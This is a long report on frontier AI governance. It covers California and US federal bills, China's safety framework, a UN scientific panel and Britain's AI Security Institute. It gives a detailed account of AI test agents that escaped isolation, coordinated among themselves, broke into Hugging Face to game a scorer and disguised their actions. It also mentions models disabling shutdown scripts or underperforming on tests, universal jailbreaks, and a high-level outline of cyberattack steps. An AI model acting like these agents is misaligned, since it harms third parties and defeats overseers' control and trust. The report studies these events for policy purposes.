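The panel also suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the work continues. The panel also wants large developers to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. The bill Newsom vetoed had a similar requirement. None of these proposals is law, and legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned on 7 December.

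### A patchwork of state laws

The technology industry's main objection is that each state could write its own rules. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the two California audit laws because they would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and called for mandatory national requirements. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, told the panel covered by Keith that conflicting rules are especially expensive for small businesses.

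That worry is reasonable for AI laws in general but weak for SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. The law also blocks new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty through equivalent federal rules if the state approves them. SB 813 directs officials to avoid duplication by accepting companies' existing audits where suitable. Schruers's association has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which about $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

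Federal attempts to override state AI laws have not yet produced a statute. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In March 2026 the White House proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

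A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. It also copied much of California's approach, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and added independent audits every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The narrower FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers.

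On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed turning that ban into a minimum standard, so that stronger state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). This would avoid a repeat of the tobacco case, in which weak federal rules displaced stronger state ones. Companies would still have to follow the strictest state's laws, so the industry would not get a single set of rules. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The version that protects state laws therefore probably has a better chance in the new Congress, though Trump could veto it.

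## China's governance framework and the World Internet Conference report

China's main official guide to AI risk, the AI Safety Governance Framework, covers more kinds of harm than the European or Californian rules, but it is not law. A national standards committee writes it under the guidance of the internet regulator, and the third version came out in September 2026. Two months later the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published a report by Chinese and foreign experts on frontier AI risks and how prepared 24 countries are for them. The report has less official standing than the framework because the experts do not represent any government.

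### Three versions in three years

The standards committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to help carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal for international cooperation on AI. In a television interview, 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng said that version 1.0 concentrated on flaws inside AI systems and risks in their use, and that version 2.0, a year later, added wider effects on society such as lost jobs.

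Version 2.0 also introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. A researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap", China Daily reported.

The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The drafters included research institutes, companies and a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). They gave AI agents and robots their own categories of risk. Wen says this is because agents have carried out tasks on their own since late 2025, so their actions online can now affect the physical world.

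### Where the framework places each risk

In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the class of a risk depends on where the risk comes from.

| Class | Source of the risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Endogenous | Flaws in models, algorithms, data or computing equipment | Invented answers, poisoned training data, models that deceive their testers |
| Application | Misuse of AI, or failures when people put it to work | Agents that exceed their permissions, robots that injure people, automated cyberattacks |
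| Derivative | AI's effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics | Lost jobs, AI that escapes human control |

Loss of control appears in all three of the Chinese framework's risk classes. A model that hides its abilities is an endogenous risk, an agent that starts a cyberattack on its own is an application risk, and AI that escapes human control altogether is a derivative risk. An official who read only one part of the framework could therefore miss most of its material on the subject. The *International AI Safety Report* covers loss of control in a single section.

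TC260's endogenous class also includes a political complaint about the danger that certain countries will use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. A chip shortage could interrupt an AI service, but it is odd to treat a foreign government's trade policy as a flaw in the technology.

OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, notes that the framework also covers "cognitive warfare", damage to cultural diversity and illegal content that threatens national ideology. It concludes that Americans worry about technology escaping human control, while China worries about technology escaping the order of state and society. This overstates the contrast, because the Chinese committee also says a good deal about AI escaping human control.

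### Loss of control and weapons knowledge

TC260 writes in the preface that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. It asks readers to watch whether AI will advance beyond what humans can predict and control. It also warns that a model pursuing a goal may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers or refuse a user's instructions.

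A box gives examples of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did worse on tests, or broke out of a test and entered real systems. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports, so the box adds no new evidence. But it shows that a committee working under a Chinese regulator takes the evidence seriously, including evidence that foreign companies published about their own models.

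The framework has covered weapons since version 1.0, which warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The EU's list of risks that developers must always assess includes radiological weapons but not missiles. One of the Chinese committee's countermeasures was to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training. This suits China's developers, many of whom publish their models' weights, because users can remove a model's refusals but cannot easily add knowledge that was left out of training. However, a model may still piece together dangerous advice from ordinary science, and an agent can look up missing information.

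### How the framework grades risk

Under version 3.0, the seriousness of a risk depends on what people use the AI for, how capable it is and how widely they use it. The same model could therefore be low-risk when it recommends films and high-risk when it helps to run a power station. There are five risk levels, according to OhmyNews, and more detailed rules for each industry are supposed to follow.

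This avoids a weakness of compute thresholds, which can miss a small model used for a dangerous task. But it works less well for a new general-purpose model that nobody has put to use yet, because the developer would have to grade the model mainly on its capability, the hardest of the three to measure.

### Agents and the countermeasures

TC260 pairs each class of risk with a set of technical countermeasures, then adds management measures and separate guidance for those who develop, deploy, operate and use AI. The most detailed new material is an appendix on agents. Under the appendix as OhmyNews describes it, a company that wanted an agent to pay its invoices, for example, would give the agent its own identity, so that records show which actions were the agent's. The agent would have access only to the invoices and the payment system. A person would have to approve risky operations, such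 as an unusually large payment. When the company retired the agent, it would cancel the agent's credentials and end any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to the way a firm hires, supervises and dismisses staff.

These are sensible precautions for a company that knows which agents it has, but they help less if an attacker hijacks an agent's credentials or poisons its memory, both of which TC260 lists as risks. Such flaws are common. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reports that a national database recorded 111 vulnerabilities associated with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in two weeks of April 2026.

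Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft version 3.0, says in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that the system for checking whether companies take the precautions combines their own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same report Wang Zhiwei, who works at the regulator's technical centre, acknowledges that China still lacks routine expert testing for contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safety guardrails. Outside verification will be of limited use without those tests.

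### Does anything in it bind?

The framework is not compulsory in itself, but Wen said in an interview that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company, and that following it may win customers' trust. Chinese companies therefore have more reason to follow it than a foreign reader might assume from the word "guidance".

The framework's contents can also become binding later. OhmyNews reports that the framework shapes national standards, which in turn shape the industry rules that companies apply. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, says it would be the first of its kind in the world.

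Existing legal duties come from other documents. In April 2026, Xinhua reports, the regulator and four other departments issued rules requiring security assessments and algorithm registration for AI services that imitate human companions. On 8 May the regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines on agents. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk, tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents, and say that users should keep the final decision.

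### The World Internet Conference report

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is meant to be the first in an annual series. Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, the British Standards Institution and SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management. Everyone who wrote the text works for a Chinese research institution or the Conference itself, so the report is less international than its list of contributors suggests.

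The World Internet Conference report defines frontier AI by capability, with no compute threshold, and includes specialised models. Its definition therefore covers the biological design tools that California's law leaves out. The report excludes military uses, although it acknowledges that they matter for safety.

They sort risks into five areas according to who or what suffers the harm.

| Area | Example | Severity, in the writers' judgement |
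|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Scammers imitating senior American officials with AI voices | Substantial harm, with incidents rising fast |
| Information integrity | A fake video of an Irish presidential candidate withdrawing | Substantial harm, reaching more people |
| Critical systems | Banks relying on the same few suppliers of chips, cloud services and models | Growing harm, possibly large effects |
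| Social cognition and structure | Pupils doing about 17% worse in exams after losing an AI tutor that gave them answers | Limited harm so far, building up over time |
| Catastrophic and existential | Models breaking out of tests and affecting real systems | First harms emerging, severe potential consequences |

The report treats the first three areas as the most pressing now. It cites an OECD database of media reports, which lists about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. According to a footnote, the number of reports can grow faster than the number of incidents, for example because journalists pay more attention. The judgement is reasonable as a description of present harm. But a count of past incidents is weak evidence about a disaster that has not happened yet, so it can't show that the other two areas matter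 less.

The report treats "catastrophic and existential risks" as a single category, defined as risks with widespread consequences that are hard to reverse and could threaten humanity's long-term survival and development. The category mainly covers loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. A chemical attack that killed 200 people with a model's help could meet California's definition of a catastrophe, but would probably count as misuse in the report.

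The World Internet Conference report goes further on superintelligence than the *International AI Safety Report*, which recommends no policies. The conference report says that humanity has no rigorous scientific guarantee of keeping such systems under control. It calls for developers to proceed cautiously until safety is established, but does not propose a ban.

### Matching the response to the risk

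Governments cannot give every risk the same attention, so the World Internet Conference report proposes choosing a response based on how urgent the risk is and how severe the harm could be. A risk is more urgent if the harm is already happening, if it spreads quickly or if there is little time to intervene. Severity depends on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

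| Urgency | Possible consequences | Response | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Local | Contain the harm quickly and warn others | A wave of voice-cloning scams |
| Lower | Widespread and gradual | Monitor for years and adjust early | Fewer jobs for young office workers |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Test before release and keep a way to stop the system | A model that could help design a pathogen |
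| Lower | Local and easy to correct | Routine checks and periodic review | A chatbot that misstates a shop's refund policy |

The rule depends on the situation, so two risks from the same area can need different responses. It also lets officials move a risk from one row to another as evidence arrives. But the rule has no numerical thresholds, which matters most for dangers that nobody has yet seen. Large-scale loss of control would count as urgent mainly because there might be little time to intervene, and experts disagree about how much. Two officials could therefore apply the rule to the same new model and disagree about whether to demand tests before release or choose long-term monitoring.

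### How the readiness assessment works

The report also assesses how well 24 countries are prepared, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Researchers looked for evidence on 130 items, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents and whether reports must cover near misses. They grouped the items into 22 indicators, and the indicators into six dimensions, then placed each country in a tier for each indicator. The top two tiers, S and A, mean that the country has "relatively stable arrangements". The institutions and organisation dimension has four indicators, so the 24 countries received 96 ratings, of which 51% were in the top two tiers.

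| Dimension | Ratings in the top two tiers | Weakest indicator, with number of countries in those tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and ability to put policy into practice (7) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registers of AI systems and audits of their activity (6) |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border information sharing and exercises (7) |
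| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting of incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Limits on permissions and control of deployment (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

Countries find it easier to write standards than to control what companies deploy. Sixteen of the 24 had stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only five had them for deployment controls. Fewer than 30% had them for any of the weakest indicators in the table. These indicators include cross-border exercises, so the first joint response to a serious AI accident could well be improvised.

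High-income countries did better overall. Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident* reported that Zeng had already presented this finding at a seminar in July. The comparison with poorer countries is weak because the lowest income group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, and because the writers chose countries partly for the public information available about them. They say the results are not a ranking and do not apply to countries outside the sample.

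The scores also depend on what a government publishes, so a country that tests models in secret could look less prepared than it is. France, Germany and Italy share the EU's AI Act, so one law may have raised three countries' scores. The assessment is better at finding arrangements than at showing whether they work. Some items do cover real action, such as suspending a product or investigating an incident, but a country can have an emergency plan that fails when it is needed. China is one of the 24 countries assessed, and most of the assessors work there, so outsiders have good reason to check the ratings.

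### Do these documents show Chinese state policy?

The answer matters to foreign governments, which want to know whether Beijing would cooperate on limiting the most dangerous AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat version 2.0 of the framework as an account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes version 3.0 to "the Chinese government". This overstates the framework's legal status, but there is good evidence that China's top leaders support it.

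In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Version 3.0 of the framework, published two months later, repeats that list almost word for word in its fifth principle. MIRI is an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI, so it has a reason to collect encouraging quotations, but readers can easily check the match in wording. The day after the framework's release, a foreign ministry spokesman cited it when reporters asked about American warnings of AI risk (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026)).

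Other evidence suggests that concern about catastrophe has limited influence on policy. The framework makes promoting innovation the "first priority". CAICT, a state research institute, gave loss of control "medium-low priority" in a report because it considered the danger very severe but unlikely in the near term, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Outlook India notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Chinese officials are also worried about American models as well as AI in general. The minister of state security has warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

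Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* offers the narrower reading that the annual updates help the internet regulator keep its influence over AI policy. This reading fits the evidence well. The framework is a good guide to what the regulator worries about and what it may require next, but the enacted rules on agents and human-like services are better evidence of what the state will enforce today. The World Internet Conference report is evidence of what Chinese experts are willing to write with foreign colleagues. It states that it does not represent any country's position, so quoting it as Beijing's view would be a mistake.

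On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The Chinese statement a day later used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the next exchange was due by November. The agreement shows that both governments see some danger in an AI accident that the other side misreads, but it does not commit either to restrict a model. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI失控风险浮现 专家吁建立多层防线加强跨国合作* reported that neither country had joined a recent AI safety statement by more than 20 countries and regions.

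The incident channel also needs an agreed definition of an incident. Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua University, said at the forum covered by Lianhe Zaobao that such a channel could reduce misjudgement, but that people were still working out how serious an accident must be before one country tells another. Without an agreed threshold, each government can decide for itself whether to use the channel.

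## The United Nations scientific panel and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Ten days before the attack, a new United Nations panel of scientists had warned in its first report that people lacked reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems. The panel's first thematic brief, published in September, was about the breach.

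### The panel and its mandate

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution A/RES/79/325 of 26 August 2025, and later appointed its 40 members. They serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. Two are from the United States and two from China. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. According to the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), UN staff support the panel but do not direct its scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve its findings.

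The panel writes an annual report and shorter briefs on urgent subjects for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments. The panel can inform policy but not prescribe it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the panel would let all member states "engage on an equal footing" whatever their technical capacity, as Newswav's *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* reports. The resolution excludes military AI, so the panel can study a private group that uses a model to make a biological weapon, but not an army that does so.

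### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. The findings cover seven domains: AI science; uses in health, education and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and management and governance. They range much more widely than the eight risks in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. The panel cites that report repeatedly, and Bengio leads both projects, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent.

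The panel found that AI can help attackers and can itself be attacked. Its main example of a new capability is finding software flaws. Advanced models found one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Firefox browser developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of such models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Defenders benefited in these cases, but attackers could use the same ability. AI agents are also easy to hijack. In tests, attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

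The panel was less certain about biological weapons. It wrote that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but listed the extent of the risk among the questions science cannot yet answer. The trial with 153 novices supports that caution.

The panel's most quoted claim is that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". A guarantee would require a method for showing in advance how an agent will behave in untested situations, and no such method exists. The claim does not mean that agents usually disobey, but the panel added that cases of disobedience are accumulating and that leading models are getting better at producing misleading test results.

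The panel found that developers set their own risk thresholds and design most of the tests, without standard methods or outside verification. It also found that governments and companies use more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, but rarely measure whether they work. The panel wanted evaluators to test the model together with its tools, surroundings and users, rather than the model alone. It warned that putting a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome.

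The panel found that most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It cited a UN estimate that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. These countries depend on tests run by others, usually in English, although models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. A test of English-language fraud, for example, is a poor guide to scams in East Africa that use local languages and mobile money. The panel suggested regional AI safety institutes, and secondments to give regulators technical experience.

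### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To complete a task, an agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another.

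OpenAI had seen warning signs for two months. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, except 13 July, the date of Hugging Face's response.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–26 May | In training, agents with tasks they cannot complete begin to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. Some reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices. |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to the service. |
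| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the run. They decide that it does not have to stop. |
| 4–5 July | The service fails. OpenAI discovers the intrusion and takes the service offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them. |
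| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| 19 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own research systems and set off an alert. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach, tells Hugging Face and stops the evaluation. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident to the public. |

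Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the hack to "between May and July". This combines the earlier incidents with the breach itself, which took place from 11 to 13 July.

The agents ran code on 41 of the production "workers" that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They changed one private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products. OpenAI wrote that the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

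### How many agents took part, and why

METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, sent Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt to OpenAI to investigate. For their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they read the agents' messages and a large sample of their written reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

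Most of the agents therefore took no part in the attack. But of 533 agents already active on the board when it began, more than 90% quickly joined. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because it might help the other agents.

The agents ran on two models. Most of the damage came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public in a version with more safeguards.

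The first explanation of the motive, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, was that the agents wanted the answers to the test. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding records of other ExploitGym runs. Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got it, so they went looking for information about the scorer.

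The agents broke into another company to get round such a check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched one on, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

The agents also tried to hide their cheating. In about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent disguised actions as something else, though all the examples they found were small trials. The reasoning they saw was about deceiving the scorer, not people. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing by running risky experiments to benefit the group.

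The investigation has important limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could study and could remove confidential material from their report. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They could not run the research model themselves, and their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

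### Discovery and containment

OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack on Hugging Face almost by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected its data. The alert two days later concerned OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI recognized the link only after its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had stolen the same credentials.

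OpenAI then stopped all ExploitGym runs, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and blocked its test environments from the internet. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training of the main model involved and of models derived from it. On 29 July, however, it found one more version from the family still in use.

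### Loss of control as a threat model

In the threat model behind the panel's brief of 21 September, harm requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Removing any one of these conditions should therefore prevent the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* gives nearly the same three conditions.

An AI system has a misaligned "goal" if its actions consistently work together towards something that conflicts with what the user intended. The term does not imply that the system has feelings or wishes. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's contrast between misaligned goals and ordinary mistakes. If a chatbot gives a wrong date because it lacks knowledge, a better model will probably get the date right, but a better model may be more effective at reaching the wrong result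 if that is what an agent is working towards.

The unwanted goal in the breach, which OpenAI had not assigned, was to cheat on the test and conceal the evidence. Getting onto the internet and breaking into Hugging Face were steps towards that goal.

The agents plainly had the capability, since they found flaws that the software's makers did not know about, and hundreds of them divided up the work. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. A test that gives one agent one task would have underestimated what the group could do.

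The agents had the opportunity because they shared a service that did not keep them apart, several safeguards were off, and OpenAI restarted the tests two days after finding the earlier intrusion. The brief lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response.

The incident still fell well short of a severe loss of control. People could stop the agents once they noticed them. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July without knowing that they came from OpenAI, and OpenAI could turn off the computers running the models. The agents' goal was also narrow, since it concerned a test score. Nobody was hurt, and nothing in the reports suggests damage near the $1 billion in California's definition of a catastrophe.

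However, OpenAI did not stop the agents for twelve days after they first reached the internet on 8 July. Ending a run also does not remove what an agent has already stored elsewhere. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded from this that stopping one incident does not show that people can reliably control agents, especially as agents become more capable and harder to monitor. It warned that safeguards that work now may fail once agents can understand them and plan around them. The panel also said that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure in one company can spread to others and across borders. In its brief, the panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it rejects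 treating the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.

### Poor security or bad training?

The panel calls poor security the "default interpretation" of the breach, and a lot of evidence supports this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or did not act on several warnings. Staff knew about the message board in May and again in June, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not learn of its significance. Many agents shared the same credential. OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, a more careful company could have prevented the breach with existing measures.

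The panel worries more about the other reading, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly break safety instructions. The behaviour began in May during training, on a spreadsheet task unrelated to hacking. Some of the agents in the July attack ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board was in use, so training may have rewarded what they did there. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

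Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, gave a milder description, telling Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. His description is more reassuring about malice than about training, because an agent that does harm only as a means to a high score could do so in any task where the score matters enough.

The two readings are compatible. Weak security explains how the agents got out, and training is the most likely explanation for why they tried. The security failures are much better documented, because no outsider has yet examined how the model's training shaped its behaviour. It would help to know whether the same agents would still cheat if every task were possible. If they wouldn't, repairing the tests would remove much of the danger. But companies cannot make every task possible in ordinary use, and an agent that breaks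 into other people's computers when it gets stuck is unsafe even behind good defences. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

### Governments' responses and objections to the panel

"The world cannot govern what it cannot understand," Guterres says on the panel's page for the *Preliminary Report*. He presented the report five days before the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, so officials had little chance to study a document with several hundred references. They also met without knowing about the best evidence for the report's warning. OpenAI had taken its compromised service offline the day before the meeting opened and resumed the evaluations the day the meeting closed.

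Governments reacted more visibly in September. On the day the brief came out, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister led the effort. Guterres welcomed the declaration and noted a call for countries to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. If this is the statement by more than 20 countries and regions that Lianhe Zaobao described, neither the United States nor China has joined it. An institution without them would have little influence over most frontier developers.

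Tech Policy Press argues that the panel has not shown that it is independent of industry or governments. Member states appointed the experts from a list drawn up by the secretary-general, and the panel has to finish its reports in time for a political meeting whose date it does not choose. The article compares the panel with the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The panel's September statement that its findings need no UN approval answers part of this criticism. The brief shows that the panel is willing to criticise a leading company by name, but this does not settle the question of industry influence. The brief's figures for the number of agents and messages also match those of METR and Redwood, which relied on data from OpenAI.

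Another article in Tech Policy Press says the panel's remedies could worsen a problem the panel itself identifies. The panel warns that a few firms in a few countries control the chips, data and talent for advanced AI, and it encourages other countries to attract private investment in their own infrastructure. But a country can build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models. This objection is strong against the advice on infrastructure but weaker against the proposal for regional safety institutes, because a government can learn to test a foreign model without being able to build one, provided the developer gives it access. The panel's next annual report is due before the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

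## Britain's AI Security Institute and Parliament

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the most respected government bodies for testing frontier AI, but no British law requires developers to let it test their systems. On 18 November 2026 a House of Commons committee called for such a law. Eleven days later AISI's directors warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham responded with a plan for an international agreement but did not announce a bill on frontier AI.

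### What the institute does

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By late 2025 its staff had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's first public overview of the results. They give models exams in biology and chemistry, have agents attack simulated computer networks, try to get past companies' safeguards, and run trials with human volunteers. AISI's budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million a year that its American counterpart gets, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

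To test safeguards, AISI's staff pose as attackers and look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. They found one for every system they tested. This took an expert ten minutes with one model, using a publicly known technique, but more than seven hours and a new technique with another model released six months later. Most of the progress was in blocking biological misuse. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, so protection seems to depend mainly on how much work a company puts into safeguards.

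The AI Security Institute also found that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology experiment, compared with people who had only the internet. This effect was much larger than the one found in the trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The two results are compatible because a novice needs more than a good plan to succeed in the laboratory.

Developers give AISI access to their models voluntarily. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that this arrangement does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees.

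### Cyberattack as a threat model

In this threat model, criminals or a hostile state use AI to do the skilled work of breaking into computers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes "The Last Ones", one of AISI's simulated attacks, in which an agent has to steal data from a protected database on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, which include:

- Reconnaissance: finding out which machines and programs are on the network.
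- Exploitation: using a flaw in a program to run commands on a machine.
- Credential theft: stealing passwords or digital keys.
- Lateral movement: using this access to reach other machines.
- Reverse engineering: working out how an unfamiliar program functions.
- Exfiltration: copying the data out of the network.

An agent must be very reliable at each step to complete a chain this long. If it had a 95% chance of completing each step and could not retry, it would finish all 32 steps about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish about 72% of the time. A small improvement in a model can therefore turn an attack that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

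In *AI cyber threats*, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders that the most serious attacks had long relied on a few highly skilled criminals. AI could give others that skill and let one group run many attacks at once. Stealing one company's data would not be a catastrophe, but using similar steps to shut down a power grid or many hospitals could be.

### How fast the abilities are growing

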